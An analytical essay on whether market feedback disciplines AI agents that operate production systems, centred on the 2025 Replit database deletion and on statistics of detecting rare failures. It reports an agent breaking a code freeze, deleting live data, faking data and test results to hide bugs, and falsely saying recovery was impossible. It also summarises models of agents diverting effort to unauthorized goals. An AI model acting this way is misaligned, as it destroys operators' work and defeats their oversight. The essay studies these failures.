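# Feedback for autonomous AI agents operating production systems and infrastructure

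## Agents in production and the argument that the market will correct them

A production system is the live software, data and machines that users depend on, such as a web shop that takes orders, the database that stores them and the rented servers that both run on. Engineers keep separate copies for development and testing, where a mistake that can lose customers' orders in production wastes only an afternoon of someone's work.

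Engineers used to run production systems themselves, using scripts they had written. AI agents now do some of that work. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or calling a cloud provider's interface. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that repeatedly perceives its surroundings, reasons and acts without human intervention. An operating agent is one that changes or runs a production system, rather than only writing code or answering questions.

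Suppose the shop's checkout page becomes very slow at three in the morning and a monitoring program alerts the agent. The agent pulls the last hour of logs, the records that software keeps of its activity, and finds the same error hundreds of times. The database is refusing new connections because it already has a hundred open, the maximum its settings allow. That limit was high enough until yesterday, when somebody doubled the number of servers. The agent raises the limit to two hundred and watches the error count for a few minutes. If the count falls, the agent leaves a note for the engineer who wakes up at seven. An episode is one task like this, with an outcome somebody could learn from.

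*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides cloud management into provisioning (creating and connecting servers and networks), updates, and monitoring. An agent can do this work by writing a program, typing commands, editing a file that declares what the infrastructure should look like, or clicking through the provider's web portal. All four methods call the same underlying interface, which can create, read, change or destroy a resource.

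Destructive actions, meaning those that delete, overwrite or shut down something of value, are a normal part of operating production systems. For example, to move a virtual machine (a rented slice of a server) from the standard type to the cheaper "spot" type, an agent that works by typing commands has to save an image of the machine, destroy it, and build a new one from the image. So nobody can make an operating agent harmless by taking away every destructive action. The worst destructive actions are also irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects at acceptable cost in the time available.

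The model produces text, some of which proposes commands to run on production systems. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and permissions, runs each command and passes the result back. It may first show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the action. When the command runs, the cloud provider's software checks whether the credential sent with it allows the action, but not whether the action is wise.

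Several parties contribute to each command an agent runs. The model developer trains the model, and the vendor, which may be the same company, sells the agent product. The infrastructure provider hosts the servers, databases and backups on which the agent acts. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and is responsible for overseeing it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, treats agent failures as failures of the whole system, in which a model's behavior combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three deletions of production databases, on Replit and at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. In each case, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because a copy was outside the agent's reach.

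It is hard to say how often agents operate production systems, because most of this work happens inside companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent called Claude Code, sorted about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of sessions spent operating software, which covers deploying, configuring, running pipelines and monitoring, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of those sessions probably touched only test systems, so the share that reached production may be lower. But the sample leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial part of all activity.

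### The argument in six premises

The optimistic argument is that a vendor whose agent wrecks customers' databases will lose those customers, so a vendor that wants to stay in business has to build an agent that doesn't. This argument relies on market feedback, meaning the pressure that purchases, cancellations, complaints, reputation, lawsuits and insurance prices put on vendors and model developers. It holds only if six things are true.

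1. Buyers want agents that do no damage, enough to pay more for them or to leave a vendor whose agents do damage.
2. Failures occur often enough for somebody to notice them.
3. Somebody traces each failure to the right cause. This step is attribution: deciding which component or person caused it.
4. The buyer can judge the agent's work, and so can tell a good job from one that merely looks finished.
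5. The loss reaches whoever can fix the fault.
6. That party fixes the general disposition (the model's tendency to act a certain way across many situations) and not only the single case.

Each of the six premises can be partly true, in which case the market pressure is weaker but still present. How true they need to be also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A shop owner may be content if the vendor blocks the exact command that deleted the shop's database. Someone who cites market pressure as a reason for optimism about AI in general needs more, because later agents will meet situations that no past incident covered. That broader argument depends heavily on whether vendors repair agents' dispositions.

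### Who has made the argument

The fullest statement of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that market forces will drive this change because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense." They give developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents, expect the market to supply an adequate incentive in many cases, and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Narayanan said much the same in an interview with O'Reilly, where he called safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions." Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment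 Institute, 2026) argues for making society more resilient without restricting what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that organizations let a system near consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. Their example is a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. On this account, organizations get much of their feedback early, while the stakes are small.

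Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse outcomes and was about to close when they wrote. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause market success. They may well be right, but by their own account a big part of Cruise's decline was the loss of its license, which was a regulator's decision. The case therefore supports the mix of market forces and regulation they recommend more than it supports relying on customers alone.

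Vendors make a more commercial version of the case. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued on stage in December 2025 that business customers will choose the safer product. WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that she compared disclosing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash tests, and considered the market somewhat self-regulating as a result. The industry's closest equivalent to a crash-test report is the system card, which a model developer publishes on a model's tested behavior and risks. Fortune's profile of the company covered the subject under the heading "Safety leads to sales." Anthropic sells safety as a feature, so it has an interest in the claim, though it also has unusually direct knowledge of what its customers ask for.

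Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a Twitter argument recorded in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*. He argued that, at worst, nobody works out how to make such systems safe, and then nobody deploys them.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) examines when competition can make up for misalignment in individual models. It considers a user who can consult several models, each built by a provider with its own aims. The user can get the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model from several misaligned ones if the market as a whole is approximately aligned, which means roughly that some blend of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. This result depends on the user being able to play the providers off against one another. A firm that gives a single agent access to its database can't do that, at least while the agent is running.

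### One model with both answers in it

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts the case for and the case against into the same equations. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In the model a firm hands an agent some computing capacity, A. The agent spends part of it, b, on a task that nobody authorized, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

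m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The function f gives the agent's score on the unauthorized task, and m is the fraction of profit that humans can expect to keep.

Market discipline works through Π. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, so diverting another unit forfeits more profit.

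The weakness in the argument is that m falls as diversion rises. Diversion raises the probability q of a loss that hits all firms together and leaves only a fraction ρ of output, so m equals 1 − q + ρq. If ρ is one half, a rise in q from 10% to 30% cuts m from 0.95 to 0.85. Useful work is then worth less to the agent, while the score on the unauthorized task is worth the same as before, so the agent diverts more. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy may settle at low or high diversion, and for some parameter values either level can sustain itself.

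Pinter asked several frontier language models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers led to a single outcome in which diversion was fairly low and the shared risk added little, "for now." Pinter presents this as an exploration, and it is hard to treat it as more.

The model is more relevant to the general argument that the market will correct agents than to cases where an agent destroys a database. In the model, market pressure acts directly on an agent that cares about profit, and no customer complains or cancels. Pinter also excludes useful work that fails, which fairly describes an agent that deletes a database while trying to complete a migration. The point about shared losses still applies, since a price can only restrain a risk that shows up in somebody's accounts.

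### Doubts about the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list three exceptions. The competitive benefits of AI might be so large that firms race to deploy it with too little control. A deployer might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy would be no consolation for the harm it caused. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, which is close to the work of agents that operate production systems. Or a small deployer's failure might spread because its agent escapes and copies itself.

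Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all raced to the bottom on safety, because they could push the costs onto others and because customers and workers found safety hard to assess. Regulation ended those races by making the firms bear the costs. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on AI, makes a similar argument in the talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*. Companies usually make safe products because of market incentives, liability law and regulation, but these incentives may be too weak if buyers know much less than sellers. Competition can then push spending on safety below the level that would be best for society.

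In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that the market's main failure is in protecting people outside the sale. They grant that AI companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputation and prompt regulation. But they point to competitive pressure to move fast, and to harms such as threats to national security or large-scale social disruption, which markets handle poorly because the buyer doesn't pay for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also acknowledges the difficulty of balancing safety with commercial pressure in Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

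Worse, the market may reward the wrong behavior. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimizing language models to compete for an audience, in settings such as sales, election campaigns and social media, made them misaligned. A deceptive sales pitch typically harms the public, while the company that deployed the model may answer for it only if a court finds it liable. An agent that repairs servers isn't trying to win over an audience in the same sense, but it does report to a customer on its own work, and a customer who can't check that work may reward a reassuring report.

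In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks which company in the supply chain would pay for safety. In the paper's setup, one provider supplies a model to several competing firms. Both sides can spend money on safety training, but only the firms suffer when something goes wrong. The provider invests first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own training and compete for sales.

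Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. This makes sense because, in the model, a firm gains sales when its costs fall relative to its rivals'. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every firm and it recovers only part of that benefit through the access fee. If the firm is an agent vendor and the provider is a model developer, customers could put considerable pressure on the vendor while the company that can retrain the model faces much less. Tsoy restricts the result to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks.

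A recurring concern is who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. Zou and colleagues observe that it becomes very hard to say whether the developer, the deployer or the algorithm is responsible, and that the law does not hold the agent itself accountable. LeCun's critics worry instead about time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion below the *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* says the disagreement is about how much warning there will be and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it could not make its AI safe.

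### The optimist's case for operating agents

An optimist can accept most of these doubts and still argue that markets work well for agents that operate production systems. The customers are mostly businesses with engineers and contracts, they can compare vendors, and they are usually the first to suffer when an agent deletes their data. With the deceptive advertisement, by contrast, the company that buys the model profits and a stranger is harmed.

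Failures are also expensive and, in many cases, obvious. A shop whose database has been deleted stops taking orders within seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of visibility to explain part of the contrast between transport and social media. After a crash, people can trace the harm to the product fairly easily and the company's reputation suffers immediately, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The optimist thinks a deleted database resembles a crash in this respect.

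After a scare, a firm can ask vendors for familiar safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor point to "least privilege" (giving each user or program only the access its task requires), circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make changes reversible. Vendors can build these in without a breakthrough in model training, and customers can check for some of them before signing a contract.

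Yang and colleagues consider cloud management a good match for agents because the tasks are structured and repetitive, the provider's documentation is extensive, and the outcome is easier to validate than newly written software, which can need a large set of tests to cover all the ways it might run. For example, an operator can check whether a server exists with the right settings. Programs and typed commands also return precise codes and error messages, which the early agents in the study sometimes used to correct their mistakes on a later attempt. If the operator has kept records of the commands and their output, an engineer investigating a failure can look up which command deleted a database, which credential it used and exactly when it ran.

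## The Replit database deletion of July 2025 compared with a chat error

Replit sells an agent that builds and publishes web apps from instructions in ordinary language (a practice called vibe coding). In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's production database. The customer complained in public and Replit promised changes within days, so market feedback had about as good a chance to work as it ever gets. The agent also gave the same customer a wrong answer of the kind any chatbot might give, so the case allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of error.

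### The incident in order

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He used only Replit to build an app for browsing a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. So Lemkin was the operator, Anthropic was the model developer, and Replit was both the vendor and the infrastructure provider, relying on a database company called Neon.

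The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the story through Lemkin's posts. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he had spent $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan, and said he wasn't even mad about it. He later complained that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test (an automatic check on one small piece of code).

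Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the code. A rule in the project file replit.md required the agent to show him every proposed change and to make none without permission.

On July 18, about the ninth day, Lemkin returned to the project and found the records gone. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the database during the freeze, and it said it had. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's company, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

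The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, and he went back to building the same day. On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20. He called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He promised to separate development from production databases automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could only plan and talk. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent had lacked the right internal documentation and that Replit was fixing this.

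Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements." Two days later he wrote that he was no fan of the company but would keep using the app for now, partly because he already knew how it worked (SFist, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025).

### What Replit confirmed and what only the agent claimed

Masad confirmed that an agent working in development deleted data from a production database. The data was recovered, but accounts differ on how. Replit said a backup had restored it and attributed the agent's claim to the contrary to "hallucination," the usual term for a fluent false statement by a model. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

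Many readers never learned that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes the deletion at length but omits the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, incorrectly lists "permanent data loss."

The recovery relied on an existing mechanism, which *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained on Neon's blog two months earlier. Neon kept a history of every change to a Replit database, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could use it to return an app's code and data to any saved point in that window. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide also described rollbacks that covered database changes, so the agent's answer contradicted public documentation.

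The other widespread mistake is treating the agent's "panic" as an established cause. *Artificial intelligence*, a report by the German technology news site heise, quotes the agent's explanation that it ran `npm run db:push` because it panicked when the database appeared empty. SFist put the panic in its headline, and SaaStr's article gives it as the cause. The only evidence for it is text the model wrote afterwards, when an angry customer demanded a reason. A model can produce a plausible reason on request whether or not that reason is what led to the command.

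The agent's other statements give little reason to trust this one. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been working with it for about nine days, and that no backup was left. The explanation is also incomplete. If the database looked empty before the command ran, either something else had already removed the records or the agent had misread a query result. In projects of this kind, a command with that name usually changes the database's tables to match the definitions in the code, which can delete data, so it is a plausible cause. However, Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

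Some details changed as the story was retold. The OECD entry says the agent invented data to hide the deletion, but Lemkin was complaining about fake data, used to hide bugs, before he reported any deletion. He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register quotes this alongside his complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, while SaaStr links the warnings to the freeze. heise reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says he had spent that time on the project before the deletion, and much of the work presumably survived the rollback. Lemkin noted that the app was a demo, though the data in it was real.

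### Why the freeze did not hold

A code freeze at a software company works partly because engineers respect it and partly because somebody can switch off their ability to publish changes. Lemkin could rely only on the agent's compliance. The model received his freeze as text, along with the rest of the conversation and the output of earlier commands, and wrote its next command based on all of it. An instruction like this makes some commands less likely but not impossible. If the agent broke it once in 10,000 commands, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 commands would be close to 10%.

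After the model wrote the command, no later step took the freeze into account. The harness ran the command, and the database carried it out because the account in use had permission to change and delete tables.

An access restriction applies when a command reaches the database. If the agent's account has read-only permission, the database returns an error for any delete command, however the model wrote it and whether or not the customer's instructions were in capital letters.

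Replit could not easily impose such a restriction in July because it used a single database for previews, testing and the live app. The agent needed permission to change tables to build anything, and the tables it experimented on held the real contacts. SaaStr admitted in its article that nobody there had imagined the databases were the same.

Replit now gives each published app two databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent's commands go by default to a development database that holds test data, while the published app connects to the production database with a different address and password. The agent can read a copy of the live data but can't change the original, so if it repeated the command it ran in July, it would damage test records.

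The agent's changes can still reach live data, because it may add or delete tables and columns in development, and publishing applies those changes to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for approval. This safeguard depends on the user understanding the warning, and Replit sells to people who don't write code. Someone who publishes a renamed column without confirming that it is a rename will lose the data in it. The read-only rule covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a customer who connects a database hosted by another company has to arrange protection separately. Replit's *Data recovery* offers customers on its Core plan seven days of history from which to restore production.

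Replit also built the other features Masad had promised. Its August 1, 2025 release notes list agent access to the company's documentation and a database screen that makes development and production easier to tell apart. The September 5, 2025 notes add Plan mode, where a user can discuss and plan work with the agent before switching to a separate mode to build it. SaaStr doubted that planning alone would be a true code freeze, and it was probably right, because a user has to leave Plan mode to get anything built.

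The incident only partly explains these changes. Replit had already announced separate development and production databases on May 15, two months before the deletion, in a blog post summarized by Plushcap (2025). Lemkin's complaint probably sped up a change that was already on its way. Some old arrangements lasted until June 8, 2026, when Replit shut down the databases that copied apps had been sharing with their originals. The changes all concern what the agent can reach, what it can look up or when it may act. They protect customers, but they don't show that the model became more likely to obey a freeze, which the broad version of the market argument requires.

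### The deletion beside the wrong answer

Apart from its setting, the agent's claim about rollback was a chat error, in which a customer asked a question and got a confident, false reply. People ask chatbots many times a day whether a product can do some task, and many then try it and find out. A vendor that wants to know how often its model gets such questions wrong can collect thousands of examples or write a test with known answers. Deletions of production databases are much rarer. The 487 events in the Agent Incident Registry cover failures of every kind, not just deletions. There are surely many others that companies don't disclose, but the vendor can't learn from those unless the customer reports them.

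Lemkin could also discard the wrong answer about the rollback, which had no effect on the database, by trying the rollback himself. He had no chance to reject the deletion, because the harness had run the command before he read anything about it. A permission prompt would have given him that chance. Plan mode does the same for a whole conversation, but the agent builds nothing while it is on.

The two errors differed less in the harm they did than the headlines suggest. Lemkin believed for about a day that his data was gone for good because of the wrong answer about rollback. From the deletion itself he lost some hours and got a scare, but the app was a demo with a working backup. The errors differed mainly in how bad each could have been. The same command run on a shop's order database without a backup might have ended the business, whereas a false statement about rollback can do serious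 damage only if somebody relies on it.

Lemkin discovered both errors quickly. He noticed the missing records when he next opened the project, and he found that the agent's answer was false when he tested it. Errors by operating agents can be easier to catch than those by chatbots, since nobody may ever check a wrong fact in a chat. The fake data and false test reports in Lemkin's project took longer to detect, and they made the app appear to work better than it did. A less patient customer might have published it in that state.

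The deletion was much harder to explain than the false answer about rollback. Anyone with the quick-start guide could see that the answer was false, and Masad gave a simple cause for it, the missing documentation. Explaining the deletion would require the full record of commands, the text given to the model and the permissions on the database account, but Lemkin had only the chat window. Outsiders argued over whether to blame him, Replit or the model. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that the weakness was in the whole generation of models, not one vendor's product.

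### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered could easily have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted it and given up for more than a week, Neon's saved versions might have expired, making the deletion permanent. According to SaaStr's article, the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged it.

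Many ordinary chat errors end the same way, except that a person takes the action. Somebody who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice can't undo the consequences, and an engineer who pastes a suggested command into a terminal can delete a database without an agent. Chat does give the person a chance to catch the mistake before acting, but how much this helps depends on whether they know enough to doubt the answer, and people who ask often don't.

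Most of an operating agent's work is also far less dramatic than a deletion. It reads files, edits code that has a saved earlier version, and runs tests. When one of these steps fails, the user usually sees an error and asks for another attempt, much as in a chat. Vendors regularly see these failures and can learn from them in a similar way to chat errors. Nobody has published a count of the commands the agent ran for Lemkin, so the failure rate in this case can't be calculated. But he did get a working prototype within hours, and he thought the product was worth paying for after it had deleted his data.

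Some of those minor failures may reveal the same problem as the deletion. Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent made changes he hadn't asked for and overwrote his code, according to Tom's Hardware. Other customers had found that it ignored requests for a freeze. An agent that edits a button's color during a freeze has disobeyed the same kind of instruction as one that empties a database table. A vendor that counted those violations could have seen the problem before anyone lost a database, although most customers would probably have undone the edit without reporting it.

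## How many episodes it takes to detect a rare failure

Lemkin had been using his agent for about nine days when he learned that it could delete a database. Most customers will use an agent for much longer before it does anything that bad, and many will never see it happen. The market argument works only if failures are frequent enough for somebody to notice them. That depends on how often agents do serious damage and how many tasks one observer can watch, and ordinary statistics can show fairly precisely how the two are related.

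### Calls, tasks and incidents

People measure agents' experience in different units. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as a command or a request to a cloud provider. A task, or episode, may take dozens of calls. An incident is a failure that somebody noticed and recorded.

Suppose a firm's agent has finished 500 tasks, with 40 tool calls in each. The 500 tasks are a better unit than the 20,000 calls for estimating how often the agent does serious damage, because tasks are closer to being independent of one another. If the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy at the start of a task, every later command in that task depends on the same mistake.

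Incident counts usually come without the number of tasks that went well, so the 487 events in the Agent Incident Registry could reflect light use of a dangerous technology or heavy use of a fairly safe one. The count also depends on how bad an event must be to qualify. Newswise quotes Peter Madsen, a professor of organizational behavior at Brigham Young University, as saying that airline crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. An airline that counts errors can therefore learn from them every day, even though it may go decades without a crash.

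Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) bases its broadest measurements on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on its models. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the sampled calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop.

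Nobody can convert these figures into rates per task, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. At 40 calls per task, 0.8% of calls is about one irreversible call for every three tasks. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could then be anywhere from under 1%, if those calls are all in tasks that consist of nothing else, to almost a third, if no task contains more than one. Anthropic was able to analyze whole sessions in its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but that study covers only one product.

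The API sample has other limitations that matter for rare failures. Long workflows with many calls are overrepresented. Claude couldn't tell a real production system from a test, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. Anthropic also left out any group of similar actions with too few calls or customers, which could easily hide unusual, dangerous uses.

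One group that did appear was deploying fixes to production web applications. Claude gave it an average risk score of 3.6 out of 10, among the higher scores, and an autonomy score of 4.8. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. These figures describe what agents did and how they were supervised, but they don't show how often agents caused damage, so even a perfect version of the study would leave the failure rate unknown.

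### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance that an agent causes serious damage in any one task, and assume for now that p stays the same and that tasks are independent. A task goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n tasks go well with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent causes serious damage once in 2,000 tasks. A firm that gives it 500 tasks in a year, about two per working day, will see no such failure with probability (1,999/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or 0.78. Nearly four in five such firms would therefore have no serious damage to report that year.

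The firm doesn't know p, of course. It knows only that 500 tasks went well, and wants to know how bad the agent could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit is

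p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 500 clean tasks, the limit is 3/500, or 1 in 167. The firm can rule out a terrible agent, but it is still far from showing that the agent is good. It would need about 30,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 60 years at its present pace. A firm whose agent handles 500 tasks a day would need two months.

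The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. A busy shop would easily notice if an agent deleted its orders table, but if the agent corrupts a few old records, the firm may count the task as a success.

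Engineers worked through the same problem for aircraft and nuclear plants more than thirty years ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

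t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By the same reasoning, an agent that has completed 500 tasks without a failure has only a 50% chance of completing the next 500 without one. This is lower than the 78% above because that figure assumes a known failure rate, while someone who doesn't know the rate has to allow for the agent being much worse.

Real customers know more than that, since they may have read the system card or talked to other users. But Littlewood and Strigini found that when the required time without failure is much longer than the test, nearly all of the confidence has to come from such prior beliefs. After a thousand hours of testing, an observer can expect a median of a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before the test. Similarly, a customer who has seen 500 tasks without a failure and believes that the agent fails once in 100,000 is mostly trusting the vendor.

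### Choosing the safer of two agents

Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which agent is safer. Suppose one agent causes serious damage once in 1,000 tasks and its rival once in 2,000. A buyer who tries both can make two kinds of mistake: seeing a difference that isn't real, or missing one that is. The common practice is to limit the chance of a false difference to 5% and accept a 20% chance of missing a real one. The number of tasks needed for each agent is then approximately

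n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the two limits. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the buyer wants to detect. With these failure rates, n is about 47,000.

By then the buyer would expect about 47 serious failures from the worse agent and 23 or 24 from the better one. A sensible buyer would stop the trial before then, so it won't learn from its own experience which agent to buy. If both agents were ten times safer, the trial would have to be ten times longer.

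Large differences in failure rate are much easier to detect. A trial of roughly a thousand tasks per agent would usually distinguish an agent that does serious damage once in 100 tasks from one that does so once in 2,000. So customers can probably drive a very bad agent out of the market on their own.

People also tend to misjudge rare risks that they know only from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students chose between gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the odds. The others clicked buttons to sample outcomes from each gamble, as many times as they liked, before choosing one to play for real.

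One of the choices resembles deciding whether to keep using a risky agent. The students could lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes. Across the experiment, the samplers typically drew only 15 outcomes before choosing, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability.

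Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that small samples fully explained the effect, and that people weren't giving too little weight to the rare events they had seen. Barron and Ursino replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond sampling error. A customer with a short clean record will be too relaxed under either explanation, so it matters little to the market argument which is right.

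Students playing for cents are a poor proxy for a firm with engineers and a contract, and a failure that occurs once in 2,000 tasks is far rarer than anything in the experiment. Publicity may also have the opposite effect, because people who read a description of a rare risk tend to give it too much weight, and many prospective customers know of deletions like Lemkin's only from reading about them. A vendor that published its failure rate would give these customers an estimate of how likely such a failure is.

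### Pooling the records of many customers

The vendor, however, can pool its customers' records. With 1,000 customers like the firm above, it has records of 500,000 tasks a year and can expect 250 serious failures, or about five a week. A year of this data is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 12%.

The customers would notice too. About 220 of them would suffer at least one serious failure during the year, and a vendor that harms more than a fifth of its customers will struggle to keep them. If agents are this unreliable, market feedback should be strong.

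*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) does the same arithmetic for flight software that should fail about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli considered such tests hopeless, partly because engineers could rarely afford the equipment to test more than ten copies. An agent vendor doesn't have that problem because its customers pay to run the copies, but those customers also bear the failures, unlike the customers of a test laboratory.

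Pooling becomes less useful as agents improve. If the vendor reduces the failure rate to 1 in 200,000, it can expect two or three serious failures a year across all its customers, and 997 or 998 of the 1,000 will see none. Few customers would have a reason to leave, even if some hold data so valuable that they need a much safer agent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2022), commercial aviation's success is creating the same problem, because an industry that learns only from rare events will not learn often.

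Ordinary software shows the same pattern. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed the program as failures appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove them early and are left with rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A vendor with 10,000 copies in use would see a given fault of that kind about every six months, but a single customer would almost certainly never see it.

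### Where the pooled record misleads

The 1,000 customers are unlikely to face the same risk. Suppose 900 of them protect their live data well and suffer serious damage once in 9,000 tasks, while the other 100 let the agent work directly on live data and suffer it once in 250. The vendor still sees 250 failures in 500,000 tasks, 50 from the careful customers and 200 from the careless ones. The average of 1 in 2,000 is more than four times the failure rate for careful customers and one-eighth of the rate for careless ones.

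Littlewood and Strigini always treat a program's reliability as specific to an environment, and they note that it can vary considerably from one user to another. They also warn that a forecast from similar products can be wrong because the sample is too small, or because the new case may differ from the old ones in some important, previously unseen respect. More data reduces only the sampling error. A customer with an unusual database and home-made deployment scripts may have no real equivalent among the vendor's 500,000 tasks.

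Differences between customers can also help the vendor find the cause of failures. When a tenth of the customers have four fifths of the failures, an engineer has a good chance of finding the cause by comparing their settings with everyone else's. This works only if the vendor records how customers have set up their agents. Anthropic has had difficulty linking API calls, which suggests that some companies in the supply chain see very little of that information.

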